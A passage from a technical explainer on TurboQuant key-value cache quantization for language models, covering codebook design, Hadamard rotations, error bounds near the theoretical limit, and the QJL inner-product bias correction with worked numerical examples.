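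For a 2-bit codebook and a normal distribution with variance 1, a reasonable first guess for the centroids is ±0.5 and ±1.5, which puts the boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. Numbers between 0 and 1 have an average of 0.460, and numbers above 1 have an average of 1.525, so these become the new positive centroids. Their midpoint, 0.993, replaces 1 as the boundary. Recomputing the averages gives 0.457 and 1.519, and after more rounds the positive centroids settle at 0.453 and 1.510, with the negative centroids at −0.453 and −1.510.

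Rotated coordinates have a standard deviation of 1/√*d* instead of 1, so the computer divides the centroids by √*d*:

| Bits | Centroids in general | Centroids for *d* = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.798/√*d* | ±0.071 |
| 2 | ±0.453/√*d*, ±1.510/√*d* | ±0.040, ±0.134 |
| 3 | ±0.245/√*d*, ±0.756/√*d*, ±1.344/√*d*, ±2.152/√*d* | ±0.022, ±0.067, ±0.119, ±0.190 |

*Centroids for the normal approximation.*

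The 1-bit centroids are ±√(2/π), or about ±0.798, because √(2/π) is the average absolute value of a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1. The 3-bit centroids that *PolyKV* (2026) lists for a cache shared between agents are 0.49 apart near 0, where values are most common, and 0.81 apart at the edges. Round-to-nearest would space them evenly.

One such table works for all vectors with the same number of coordinates, regardless of token, head or layer. At 4 bits, it has 16 entries. KIVI stores a new scale and offset for every 32 numbers in the cache, while the only extra value TurboQuant-mse stores for each vector is its length.

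The indices could take slightly less space if a code gave shorter labels to the more common ones. At 2 bits, for example, about 67 percent of coordinates round to one of the two inner centroids and 33 percent to one of the outer two. Zandieh and colleagues calculated that such a code would save about 5 percent at 4 bits, where the gain is largest, and decided it wasn't worth the extra complexity.

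### An example with four coordinates

For example, the vector *x* = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) has length 1 and dimension *d* = 4. Dividing the 2-bit centroids by √4 gives ±0.226 and ±0.755, and the boundaries between them are 0 and ±0.491.

Without a rotation, 0.8 and 0.6 both round to 0.755. The zeros lie exactly on the boundary between 0.226 and −0.226, so each rounds to one or the other. The four squared errors are 0.002, 0.024, 0.051 and 0.051, which add up to 0.129. Most of the error comes from the zeros, because the codebook has no entry near them.

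Multiplying *x* by the 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix from the description of QuaRot gives (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1). These coordinates round to (0.755, 0.226, 0.755, 0.226). If the indices 0 to 3 run from the lowest centroid to the highest, the computer stores 3, 2, 3 and 2. Reversing the rotation gives about (0.98, 0.53, 0, 0). The total squared error is 0.038, less than a third of the error without rotation. Reversing the rotation doesn't change the error, because rotations preserve distances.

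If the original vector had been (4, 3, 0, 0), the computer would have stored a length of 5 and the same four indices. The reconstruction would be (4.9, 2.6, 0, 0).

The example makes the method look better than it is because the rotation happens to suit this vector. A Hadamard matrix is its own inverse, so the same rotation would turn (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) into (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and raise the error from 0.038 to 0.129. No single rotation reduces the error for every vector. Averaged over all rotations, the error with this codebook is 0.082 for every vector of length 1.

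Four coordinates are also too few for the normal approximation. Each coordinate's exact distribution is a semicircle, for which the best four centroids are ±0.22 and ±0.67. Storing the vector's length in 16 bits would add 4 bits per coordinate, compared with an eighth of a bit with 128 coordinates.

The benefit of rotation at a realistic size is easier to see with an outlier. Suppose one coordinate of a 128-coordinate key is 10 and the others are all 1 or −1. After division by the key's length, the outlier is 0.66, but the largest 2-bit centroid is only 0.134. Quantizing this vector directly gives a squared error of 0.37. With a random rotation, the average squared error is about 0.117, the same as for any other key.

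The reconstruction in the four-coordinate example has a length of 1.11 instead of 1. vLLM can optionally correct this by scaling the vector of looked-up centroids to length 1 before applying the stored length. In the example, this would reduce the squared error from 0.038 to 0.022. According to vLLM's documentation, the correction improves perplexity by about 0.8 percent at 4 bits.

### The fast Hadamard transform

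Most implementations of TurboQuant use a Hadamard transform, as QuaRot does, instead of the random matrix because it takes far less computation. The transform makes several passes over the vector.

For (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), the first pass replaces each pair of neighbouring coordinates with their sum and difference, giving (1.4, 0.2, 0, 0). The second pass does the same for coordinates two places apart, pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth, which gives (1.4, 0.2, 1.4, 0.2). Dividing by √4 produces (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1), as before. A vector of 128 coordinates needs seven passes, which pair coordinates 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 places apart. Applying the transform a second time reverses it.

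This transform contains no randomness. The usual remedy is to flip the signs of the coordinates at random before the first pass, using one fixed list of signs for all vectors:

$$y = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,H\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,x$$

Here *H* is the Hadamard matrix with entries of 1 and −1, and *s* is the list of signs. The computer needs to store only *d* signs instead of *d*² matrix entries.

The result is still less random than a full rotation. If a unit vector has only one nonzero coordinate, every rotated coordinate is exactly 1/√*d* or −1/√*d*, whatever the signs. With 2 bits, they all round to ±1.51/√*d*, and the squared error is 0.26, more than twice the average for a random rotation. With 4 bits, the same vector's error is below average, because one of the centroids is close to 1/√*d*. In *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (2026), Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and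 colleagues write that the fast transform is about as accurate as a random rotation in practice, but not on inputs built to defeat it.

vLLM uses the Hadamard transform without random signs. A comment in vLLM's code explains that the codebook is symmetric, so flipping a coordinate's sign leads to the mirror-image centroid and the same error. This is true of signs flipped after the transform, but the usual method flips them before it, which does change the error. A key with 128 equal coordinates shows the difference. The plain transform moves its entire length into one coordinate, far beyond the largest centroid, and at 2 bits the squared error is 0.95. Replacing the key with zeros would give an error of 1. Random signs would almost certainly prevent this. Real keys are unlikely to be so uniform, so the example shows a missing safeguard and doesn't predict how much accuracy vLLM loses.

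The fast transform may even be the better choice on real caches. AMD engineers compared it with random rotations and with no rotation, and found it both faster and more accurate than a random rotation (Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues, 2026, *Productionizing TurboQuant on AMD GPUs for KV-Cache-Bound LLM Inference*). They attribute the accuracy to the Hadamard matrix, which spreads an outlier equally over all coordinates, whereas a random matrix spreads it unevenly. QuaRot's weight rotations showed a similar advantage.

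### Rotating the query instead of the keys

Reading a key back, as described so far, ends with a reverse rotation. During decode, the GPU would have to do this for every key in the cache at every step. It can avoid this work by rotating the query, as QuaRot does. If *ỹ* is the list of centroids looked up for a key, then

$$\langle q, \Pi^{\top}\tilde{y}\rangle = \langle \Pi q, \tilde{y}\rangle$$

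The GPU therefore rotates the new query once, computes its inner product with each key's centroids and multiplies the result by that key's stored length. With 100,000 tokens in the cache, one rotation per query head replaces 100,000 reverse rotations per key-value head.

In the example, let the query be (1, 1, 0, 0). Its inner product with the reconstructed key is 0.98 + 0.53 = 1.51. The rotated query is (1, 0, 1, 0), and its inner product with the stored centroids is 0.755 + 0.755, which is also 1.51. The true value is 1.4. Rotating the query saves work but doesn't affect the quantization error.

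This shortcut requires all keys in a head to share the same rotation. If each key had its own, the GPU would have to rotate the query separately for every key.

A similar shortcut works for values. The attention output is a weighted sum of the values, so the GPU can compute that sum from the rotated values and reverse the rotation once, on the total. The developer ggerganov added both shortcuts to llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, soon after Google's announcement. The code rotates queries, keys and values, computes attention on the rotated vectors, and rotates the output back, as ggerganov (2026) explains in *llama : rotate activations for better quantization*.

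vLLM doesn't rotate values at all. It applies the rotation and the fixed codebook to keys, and ordinary round-to-nearest quantization to values, with a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for each value vector. At 4 bits and 128 coordinates, a key takes 66 bytes and a value 68. Together they take 134 bytes instead of 512, a factor of 3.8. Chakrabarti and colleagues chose the same arrangement because rotating values and using the codebook for them made little difference at 4 bits. Only at 2 bits did they find the extra work worthwhile.

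Both shortcuts still require converting the stored indices to BF16 for the attention arithmetic. vLLM's study of TurboQuant describes this as an important difference from FP8.

### Outlier channels and the count of 2.5 bits

For their tests on language models, Zandieh and colleagues added a step to the basic algorithm. They divided the 128 channels into 32 outlier channels and 96 others, and ran a separate copy of TurboQuant on each set. In the 2.5-bit version, the outlier channels got 3 bits and the others 2.

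Separating outliers before the rotation helps, even though the rotation would spread them out. The error after a rotation depends on the length of the whole vector, and outliers make a vector longer, so the small coordinates end up with errors in proportion to the large ones.

Suppose that the 32 outlier channels hold 90 percent of a key's squared length. Rotating all the channels together and storing them at 2 bits gives an average error of 0.117 of the squared length. Storing the outliers separately at 3 bits, where the error is about 0.03 of their own squared length, reduces the total to about 0.04. The outliers contribute about 0.03 of that, and the other channels, still at 2 bits, contribute about 0.01. The split would help much less in a vector without outliers, where the 32 channels would hold only a quarter of the squared length and the total error would be just under 0.10.

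The split costs a quarter of a bit per coordinate for the longer indices, and a second stored length adds another eighth. The paper's formula leaves out the stored lengths, and so should give 2.25 bits instead of 2.5. Gao and colleagues, who rebuilt the method from Google's released code, add two 16-bit scales for each key, one for each set of channels:

$$\frac{32\times 3 + 96\times 2 + 2\times 16}{128} = 2.5$$

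The same calculation gives 3.5 with 4 bits for the outlier channels and 3 for the others. The TurboQuant paper, however, attributes its 3.5-bit version to a different, unstated ratio of outlier to other channels. Gao and colleagues' count produces both labels, but Zandieh and colleagues may have calculated them differently. Gao and colleagues stored all values at 2 bits, so the labels in their tests apply only to keys.

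The split weakens the claim that TurboQuant does not depend on the data. The codebook is still fixed in advance, but the choice of outlier channels depends on the model's keys. The TurboQuant paper gives no rule for choosing these channels. Gao and colleagues chose the 32 with the largest norm in each head.

The two sets also fit the method's other parts less well. A set of 32 coordinates is below the size at which OrbitQuant describes the normal approximation as tight, although a codebook computed from the exact Beta distribution would solve that problem. The standard fast Hadamard transform requires a power-of-two size, so it does not fit the set of 96. vLLM's version stores all coordinates of a key with the same number of bits, so it has no such split.

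## How close the error comes to the theoretical limit

A random rotation gives every vector the same expected error, so the error of TurboQuant-mse can be worked out without knowing what the cache will contain. Zandieh and colleagues state two bounds for vectors of length 1 stored at *b* bits per coordinate. The first is an upper bound on the error of TurboQuant-mse:

$$D_{\text{mse}} \le \frac{\sqrt{3}\,\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{4^b} \approx \frac{2.72}{4^b}$$

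The second bound says that, for every possible method, at least one vector has an expected error of 1/4<sup>*b*</sup> or more. Both bounds shrink by a factor of 4 with each extra bit, so TurboQuant's error is at most about 2.72 times the lowest error that any method could guarantee for all vectors. This is what the paper's subtitle means by "near-optimal distortion rate".

### The upper bound

Rotation preserves distances, so the squared error of a vector is the sum of the squared errors of its *d* rotated coordinates. Because these coordinates all have the same distribution and use the same codebook, the expected total is *d* times the error of one scalar quantizer. That error depends only on how well 2<sup>*b*</sup> centroids can represent a single number from a known bell curve.

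Panter and Dite answered this question for large codebooks in 1951. When centroids are close together, the density hardly changes within the interval that rounds to one of them, so a number is about equally likely to fall anywhere in it. If the interval has width *w*, the average squared distance from its middle is *w*²/12. The best codebook makes the intervals narrow where numbers are common and wide where they are rare, which gives an error of about

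$$\frac{1}{12}\left(\int f(t)^{1/3}\,dt\right)^{3}\frac{1}{4^b}$$

per coordinate, where *f* is the density. For a normal distribution with variance 1/*d*, the cubed integral is 6√3π/*d*. Dividing by 12 and multiplying by the *d* coordinates gives √3π/2.

The Panter–Dite formula is a high-resolution approximation that becomes exact only as the number of centroids grows. It is therefore not a proven bound at any particular bit-width, although the TurboQuant paper states it as one for every *b*. For 1 to 4 bits, Zandieh and colleagues instead computed the best codebook numerically and reported much lower errors than the formula gives.

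Ben-Basat and colleagues object that the 1-bit error of 0.36 is not proven, since the general bound gives only 0.68 at 1 bit. Their own 1-bit method from 2021, DRIVE, came with a proof that its error is exactly (1 − 2/π)(1 − 1/*d*), or 0.361 for 128 coordinates. The objection does not change TurboQuant's figure, which can be checked in one line using the normal approximation. Each centroid is the average of its interval, so the error equals the variance minus the average squared centroid, which is 1 − 0.798², or 0.363.

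*Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (Ann, Lee and Oh, 2026) recomputes all four values as 0.3634, 0.1175, 0.0345 and 0.0095. The TurboQuant paper gives the last two as 0.03 and 0.009, which makes the method look slightly closer to the limit than it is. The TurboQuant paper also measured the error on 100,000 text embeddings, which are vectors of 1,536 coordinates that represent the meaning of a text, and the error followed the paper's predictions.

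### The lower bound

A counting argument shows where 1/4<sup>*b*</sup> comes from. With *b* bits for each of *d* coordinates, there are 2<sup>*bd*</sup> possible bit strings, so a method with a fixed decoder can produce at most 2<sup>*bd*</sup> different reconstructions. If every vector of length 1 lies within a distance *r* of a reconstruction, then balls of radius *r* around the reconstructions cover the whole sphere. In high dimensions, each ball covers only a fraction of about *r*<sup>*d*</sup> of the sphere's surface, so 2<sup>*bd*</sup> × *r*<sup>*d*</sup> must be at least 1. So *r* is at least 1/2<sup>*b*</sup>, and the squared error is at least 1/4<sup>*b*</sup>.

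This argument concerns the vector farthest from any reconstruction, but the MSE is an average. Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression gives the same limit for averages. If a point is chosen uniformly at random on the sphere, the stored bits can remove at most *bd* bits of uncertainty about it. The rest must remain in the error, whose uncertainty can't exceed that of a normal distribution with the same average squared size. The average squared error therefore can't be smaller than about 1/4<sup>*b*</sup>.

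Shannon's bound covers a fixed method applied to random vectors, whereas TurboQuant is a random method that has to handle any vector. Yao's minimax principle connects the two cases. Using a random method amounts to picking a fixed method at random. Every fixed method has an average error of at least 1/4<sup>*b*</sup> over random vectors, so the random method does too. Its expected error must therefore be at least 1/4<sup>*b*</sup> for at least one vector.

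Ann and colleagues found a mistake in the paper's version of this proof. Shannon's formula requires a vector that is spread over a region with volume, and the surface of a sphere has none. Once 127 of a vector's 128 coordinates are known, only the sign of the last is open. They corrected the proof by applying the formula to the first *d* − 1 coordinates, which gives a limit of

$$\frac{c_d}{4^{\,bd/(d-1)}}$$

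where *c<sub>d</sub>* is 0.936 for 100 coordinates and 0.991 for 1,000. For 128 coordinates and 1 to 4 bits, this is 6 to 9 percent below 1/4<sup>*b*</sup>, a difference worth at most 0.07 bits per coordinate. At high enough bit-widths, an ideal code would actually beat 1/4<sup>*b*</sup>, because knowing a vector's length nearly settles one coordinate for free. The correction is too small to change the comparison at the bit-widths used for caches, so the figures below use the simpler limit.

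### The gap at 1 to 4 bits

The factor of 2.72 applies to large codebooks. With few bits, TurboQuant-mse is closer to the limit:

| Bits per coordinate | Error | Limit (1/4<sup>*b*</sup>) | Error divided by limit | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.363 | 0.25 | 1.45 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.1175 | 0.0625 | 1.88 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.0345 | 0.0156 | 2.21 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0039 | 2.43 | 0.64 |
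| Many | 2.72/4<sup>*b*</sup> | 1/4<sup>*b*</sup> | 2.72 | 0.72 |

*Errors for vectors of length 1, using the normal approximation.*

The last column converts the ratio into bits of storage. Each additional bit per coordinate cuts the lowest possible error by a factor of 4, so a ratio of 2.43 corresponds to log₄ 2.43, or 0.64 bits. *Computed Permutation Trellis Coding* (Balın, 2026) uses the same conversion to compare number formats. It rates the 4-bit Lloyd–Max codebook at 3.36 "effective bits", meaning that an ideal method would need only 3.36 bits per coordinate to match the codebook's error.

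The gap also limits how much space any other method could save at the same error without adapting to the data. The most it could save is 23 percent of the indices' space at 2 bits and 16 percent at 4 bits. The 100,000-token Llama-3.1-8B cache takes 13.1 GB in BF16 and 3.3 GB as 4-bit indices. A method that reached the theoretical limit would save another 0.5 GB.

Much of TurboQuant's closeness to the limit comes from the rotation. According to Balın, evenly spaced 4-bit integers waste 0.86 bits on normally distributed numbers. For the same numbers, the Lloyd–Max codebook gains only 0.22 bits over rounding to those integers.

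### What could close the gap

Entropy coding saves space by giving shorter labels to more common indices. The labels identify the same centroids, so the reconstruction and its error don't change. At 1 bit, both indices are equally common, so entropy coding saves nothing. At 4 bits, the two innermost centroids are each about 12 times as common as each of the two outermost, but an index still contains about 3.8 bits of information on average, which limits the saving to about 5 percent.

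Part of the saving depends on coding several indices together. At 2 bits, the best labels for single indices are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long, and they average 1.99 bits. The information content is 1.91 bits, and only a code for groups of indices could approach that.

A larger saving requires a different codebook. Lloyd–Max centroids are the best choice when all indices take the same number of bits. With labels of varying length, an evenly spaced grid works better because its rare outer values can have long labels. *HyperQuant* (2026) notes that such a grid also needs no largest value. It describes a compression method that combines a multidimensional grid of this kind with an entropy code. For a small step *w*, the error of each coordinate is again *w*²/12, and the storage exceeds Shannon's limit by ½ log₂(πe/6), or 0.255 bits per coordinate. At 4 bits, that would save almost 0.4 bits per coordinate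 instead of 0.2.

Entropy coding makes compressed keys slower to read, which is one reason Zandieh and colleagues left it out. With 4-bit indices, the fiftieth coordinate always starts after 196 bits, so a GPU can unpack all the coordinates in parallel. With variable-length labels, it has to decode the earlier coordinates first or store extra markers. Compressed keys would also differ in size, which would complicate memory management.

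The remaining 0.255 bits are lost by rounding each coordinate separately, and only joint quantization can recover them. Joint quantization can also recover the rest of the gap without variable-length labels. At 2 bits per coordinate, a pair of coordinates has 16 possible reconstructions in a 4 × 4 grid. The four corners are a quarter of the grid but are used for only about 11 percent of pairs. A codebook designed for pairs can move those four points to where they are more useful. It can also replace the grid's rectangular cells with roughly hexagonal ones, in which points lie closer to the centre on average than in a square of the same area.

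Ann and colleagues designed such codebooks for pairs and triples of rotated coordinates. The codebooks in their method, BlockQuant, also don't depend on the data, because the joint distribution of a few rotated coordinates is known in advance. At 2 bits, BlockQuant lowers the error from 0.117 to 0.108 with pairs and to 0.101 with triples. At 1 bit, pairs don't lower the error.

Larger groups need much larger codebooks. A codebook for triples at 4 bits per coordinate has 4,096 entries. In Ann and colleagues' GPU timings, an exact search took 0.65 seconds, compared with 0.022 seconds for TurboQuant-mse. A lookup table that narrows the search to a few likely entries reduced the time to 0.027 seconds.

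| Code at 4 bits per coordinate | Choices when storing | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|
| TurboQuant-mse | 16 per coordinate | 0.64 |
| BlockQuant, pairs | 256 per pair | 0.50 |
| BlockQuant, triples | 4,096 per triple | 0.43 |
| Balın's trellis code | 65,536 states per coordinate | 0.07 |

Balın's trellis code gets closest to the limit by making each reconstructed number depend on the preceding stored bits as well as its own. Codes that compress coordinates in short groups can't come this close. *Provably Near-Optimal PQ in the Extended Zador Model* (2026) explains that Shannon's formula underestimates the error of such codes, which typically cover 2 to 16 coordinates in product quantization. A method that must compress each key quickly can therefore close only part of the gap.

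### What "near-optimal" covers

The limit of 1/4<sup>*b*</sup> applies to methods that must work for every possible vector. Real keys have regularities, and a method designed to use them can do far better. As an extreme example, if 96 of a key's 128 channels were always 0, a method designed for such keys could use the whole 2-bit budget on the other 32 channels, at 8 bits each. Its error would be about 0.00004, compared with the limit of 0.0625 for arbitrary vectors. Real caches are much less regular than this, but their outlier channels are one regularity, and TurboQuant takes advantage of it by splitting them from the other channels.

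The theorem concerns average squared error and doesn't limit how often an individual error is much larger than average. RaBitQ, an earlier method based on rotation, does guarantee such a limit. For inner products, the corresponding factor for TurboQuant-prod is about 17, rather than 2.72.

The theorem's bit count includes only the indices, because all its vectors have length 1. Storing a real key's length takes another eighth of a bit per coordinate. At 2 bits, including this increases the gap to the limit from 0.46 to 0.58 bits.

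An error near the theoretical limit can still be large. An MSE of 0.1175 at 2 bits means that the reconstruction typically differs from the original by about 34 percent of the vector's length. Even an ideal method would be off by 25 percent. The theorem doesn't show whether a language model tolerates errors of this size, because the MSE gives equal weight to errors in a token that receives almost no attention and errors in a token that determines the answer.

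## Why inner products come out too small, and the one-bit correction

On average, TurboQuant-mse makes the inner products between queries and keys too small, by 36 percent at 1 bit per coordinate, 12 percent at 2 bits, 3.5 percent at 3 bits and 1 percent at 4 bits. TurboQuant-prod removes this average shortfall with a one-bit correction, the quantized Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform (QJL). The correction adds random error, and the developers of vLLM's version left it out.

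### Where the bias comes from

The bias follows from the Lloyd–Max rule that each centroid is the average of the numbers that round to it. Let *y* be a rotated key of length 1, and *ỹ* the list of centroids that replace its coordinates. The product of a centroid *c* and a coordinate that rounds to it averages *c*². Over the whole vector, the average of ⟨*y*, *ỹ*⟩ therefore equals the average squared length of *ỹ*, and the MSE simplifies:

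$$D_{\text{mse}} = \mathbb{E}\lVert y-\tilde y\rVert^2 = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\langle y,\tilde y\rangle + \mathbb{E}\lVert\tilde y\rVert^2 = 1 - \mathbb{E}\langle y,\tilde y\rangle$$

A key's inner product with its own reconstruction should be 1, but on average it is 1 minus the MSE.

Most queries point in a different direction from the key. The part of a query perpendicular to the key contributes nothing on average, because a random rotation is equally likely to push the reconstruction either way. Only the part along the key remains, so for any query *q* and key *x*

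$$\mathbb{E}\langle q,\tilde x\rangle = (1-D_{\text{mse}})\,\langle q,x\rangle$$

At 1 bit and 128 coordinates, every coordinate becomes 0.0705 or −0.0705. The key's inner product with its reconstruction then averages 128 × 0.0705², or about 0.64. Zandieh and colleagues derive the exact factor, 2/π, for the 1-bit case and show by experiment that the bias fades at higher bit-widths.

For a single rotation, the estimated inner product can be too high or too low. In the four-coordinate example, it was 1.51, while the true value was 1.4. vLLM's optional length correction removes about half of the average bias. The centroid vector typically has a length of √(1 − MSE), so scaling it to length 1 reduces the average shortfall at 3 bits from 3.5 percent to 1.7 percent.

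### How QJL estimates an inner product from signs

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform multiplies vectors by a matrix *S* of independent, normally distributed random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A vector's inner product with a row of *S* is called a projection. If a query and a key are projected with the same row, the product of the two projections equals, on average, the inner product of the query and the key. *QJL* keeps the query's projections in full but stores only the signs of the key's projections, along with the key's length.

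To see why signs are enough, take one row *s* and split the query into a part along the key *k* and a part perpendicular to it. The projections of *k* and of the perpendicular part are independent, so multiplying the latter by the sign of the former gives 0 on average. The part along *k* has the projection ⟨*s*, *k*⟩ times a constant. Multiplying ⟨*s*, *k*⟩ by its own sign gives its absolute value, which averages √(2/π) times the length of *k*. Together,

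$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle s,q\rangle\,\mathrm{sign}\langle s,k\rangle\big] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\langle q,k\rangle}{\lVert k\rVert}$$

Multiplying by √(π/2) and the stored length recovers the true inner product. Averaging over all the rows of *S* keeps the estimate unbiased and reduces its random error.

The query has to stay unquantized. Using only signs from both the query and the key would give an unbiased estimate of the angle between them, but converting that angle to an inner product requires taking its cosine, which reintroduces bias. Leaving the query unquantized doesn't make the cache larger, because the cache doesn't store queries.

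With one sign per coordinate, the variance of the estimate is at most π/(2*d*) for a query and key of length 1. For perpendicular vectors, this is 57 percent more than with full projections. At 128 coordinates, the standard deviation is 0.11, which is larger than the typical inner product of two unrelated vectors of length 1. But the error is proportional to the length of the quantized vector, so QJL adds much less error when applied to a short one.

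### TurboQuant-prod step by step

The short vector in TurboQuant-prod is the residual, the error that remains after ordinary quantization. To store a key *x* of length 1 at *b* bits per coordinate, the computer follows four steps:

1. Quantize *x* with TurboQuant-mse at *b* − 1 bits.
2. Reconstruct the key and subtract the result from *x*, which gives the residual *r* = *x* − *x̃*.
3. Store the length of *r*.
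4. Multiply *r* by the random matrix *S* and store the signs of the *d* results.

To read the key back, the computer adds an estimate of the residual to *x̃*. If *z* is the list of stored signs, the estimate is

$$\tilde r = \frac{\sqrt{\pi/2}}{d}\,\lVert r\rVert\,S^{\top}z$$

The inner product of *q* with this estimate averages ⟨*q*, *r*⟩. Adding it to ⟨*q*, *x̃*⟩ gives ⟨*q*, *x*⟩ on average, because *x̃* and *r* sum to *x*. The result is unbiased however badly the first stage rounds, and a better first stage only shortens the residual. At 1 bit, no bits remain for the first stage, so the residual is the key itself and the method is QJL.

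A key whose length isn't 1 also needs its original length stored, as in TurboQuant-mse. With 128 coordinates at 3 bits each and two 16-bit lengths, a key takes 52 bytes, compared with 50 for TurboQuant-mse. The GPU can project the query once and reuse the result for every key. For each key, it still has to add or subtract the 128 projected numbers according to the stored signs, in addition to the usual work with centroids.

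In the four-coordinate example, the key (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) had the reconstruction (0.98, 0.53, 0, 0). The residual is (−0.18, 0.07, 0, 0), with a length of 0.195. For the query (1, 1, 0, 0), the first stage gives 1.51, so the correction should be −0.11. Only the first two entries of each row of *S* matter here, because the last two coordinates of both vectors are 0. One possible draw is:

| Start of row | Projection of residual | Stored sign | Projection of query | Sign × query projection |
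|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −1.2 | −0.174 | − | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1.1, 0.3 | −0.177 | − | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| −0.4, 0.9 | 0.135 | + | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1.3, −0.6 | 0.192 | + | −1.9 | −1.9 |

The last column adds up to −2.1. Multiplying that sum by √(π/2)/4 and by 0.195 gives a correction of −0.13, which brings the estimate to 1.38, close to the true 1.4.

This draw was lucky. If the last row had started with −0.2 and 1.5, the sum would have been 1.1 and the corrected estimate would have been 1.58, which is worse than the uncorrected one. Over all draws, the standard deviation of the correction is 0.16, which is larger than the 0.11 error it is meant to remove.

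The estimate is also unbiased only on average over random draws of *S*, but a real system keeps *S* fixed, like the rotation matrix. If later queries are similar, their errors with the same key are too, so the errors don't cancel as the model generates more text.

### The price of the correction

The squared error of TurboQuant-prod comes from applying QJL to a residual whose average squared length is the MSE at *b* − 1 bits. For a query of length 1,

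$$D_{\text{prod}}(b) \le \frac{\pi}{2d}\,D_{\text{mse}}(b-1)$$

For 1 to 4 bits, this gives 1.57/*d*, 0.57/*d*, 0.18/*d* and 0.054/*d*. The TurboQuant paper prints 0.047/*d* for 4 bits because it rounds the 3-bit MSE from 0.0345 to 0.03 before multiplying by π/2.

Zandieh and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a squared error below 1/(*d* × 4<sup>*b*</sup>) for all pairs of vectors. Their general bound for TurboQuant-prod is √3π² ≈ 17.1 times this limit. This factor is the product of 2.72 from the Lloyd–Max codebook, 4 from the missing bit and 1.57 from the signs. At 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits the ratios are lower (6.3, 9.1, 11.8 and 13.9), but still far above those for TurboQuant-mse's squared error.

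TurboQuant-mse has random error too, on top of its bias, but much less of it:

| Bits | Random error with correction | Random error without | Shrinkage without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.043 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.028 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.016 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 1% |

*Standard deviation of the estimated inner product for 128 coordinates, with a key and a perpendicular query of length 1.*

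At 3 bits, the correction makes the variance about 5.5 times as large. Paolo D'Alberto of AMD puts the ratio at 2π, or about 6.3, in *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant*. He assumes that removing a bit quadruples the MSE, but going from 3 bits to 2 multiplies it by 3.4.

The correction helps most when the query and key are closely aligned, because the bias is a fixed percentage of their true inner product. With 128 coordinates, the correction reduces the overall squared error only if the cosine of the angle between them exceeds about 0.28 at 1 bit or 0.51 at 2 bits. At 3 bits or more, TurboQuant-mse has the smaller squared error for every query.

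The correction is more useful for vectors with more coordinates, because the variance falls in proportion to 1/*d* while the bias stays the same. With 1,536 coordinates, the thresholds are about 0.08, 0.15, 0.29 and 0.59 at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits respectively.

This agrees with Zandieh and colleagues' comparison of the two versions on text embeddings with 1,536 coordinates, where TurboQuant-prod estimated inner products better at low bit-widths and TurboQuant-mse did better at high ones. At 2 bits, the bias of TurboQuant-mse grew as the average inner product of the pairs rose from 0.01 to 0.17, while the spread of TurboQuant-prod's errors stayed constant. Those embeddings had twelve times as many coordinates as a typical attention head, so for keys, TurboQuant-mse should start to do better at a lower bit-width.

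### Why softmax may tolerate shrinkage better than noise

Google's blog post describes QJL as an error-checker that removes bias, "leading to a more accurate attention score". The theorem supports the claim that QJL removes bias, but it doesn't imply greater accuracy, and there is reason to expect lower accuracy in attention.

TurboQuant-mse shrinks every key's average score by the same percentage, which keeps the scores in order and makes the weights only slightly more even. In the three-token example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The 3.5 percent shrinkage at 3 bits changes those weights to 0.655, 0.250 and 0.095.

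Random errors differ from key to key, so they can change the order of the keys' scores. Suppose a query and a key each have length √128, as they would if their coordinates were around 1 in size. After attention divides by √128, the table's 3-bit random errors become score errors of 0.43 with the correction and 0.18 without it. If the first score is too low by this amount and the second is too high by the same amount, the attention weights are 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10 with the correction. Without it, they are 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10, including the effect of shrinkage.

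Unbiased scores also don't produce unbiased weights. Softmax exponentiates each score, so an upward error adds more than an equal downward error removes. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the exponentiated score is too large on average by a factor of *e*<sup>σ²/2</sup>. The excess is about 10 percent when σ is 0.43 and 2 percent when it is 0.18. It largely cancels if it is the same for all keys, but keys with larger norms have larger errors, so they gain weight at the expense of the others.

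*Quantized Keys Steal Attention* (2026) examines a case where the excess can't cancel. Some video generators keep quantized keys from earlier parts of a video alongside unquantized keys for the current part. Random errors inflate only the quantized keys' weights, so those keys take attention away from the others. The paper proposes subtracting about half the error variance from each quantized key's score before softmax.

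This reasoning from formulas doesn't show that shrinkage is harmless. In a long context, one relevant token may share the attention weight with a great many irrelevant ones. A token that scores 12 points above each of 100,000 others gets 62 percent of the weight, but shrinking the scores by 3.5 percent reduces that to 52 percent. Shrinkage can also distort the weights when a cache keeps some tokens at full precision, because only the compressed tokens' scores shrink.

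### Tests on language models and simulated keys

The developers who added TurboQuant to vLLM in pull request 38479 omitted QJL because, according to vLLM's documentation, more than five independent groups had found that it hurt attention by amplifying variance through softmax. The documentation doesn't include the groups' names or results, so the most useful evidence comes from a published comparison by AMD engineers.

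Chakrabarti and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit keys and values, keeping the rotation and the total number of bits fixed. The model scored 73.6 percent without QJL, and every version that applied QJL to keys scored lower. The loss was largest when the random matrix *S* had independent random entries, which the TurboQuant algorithm specifies and many community implementations use. When they made the rows of *S* perpendicular or used a randomised Hadamard transform, the score came within 4 percentage points of the result without QJL.

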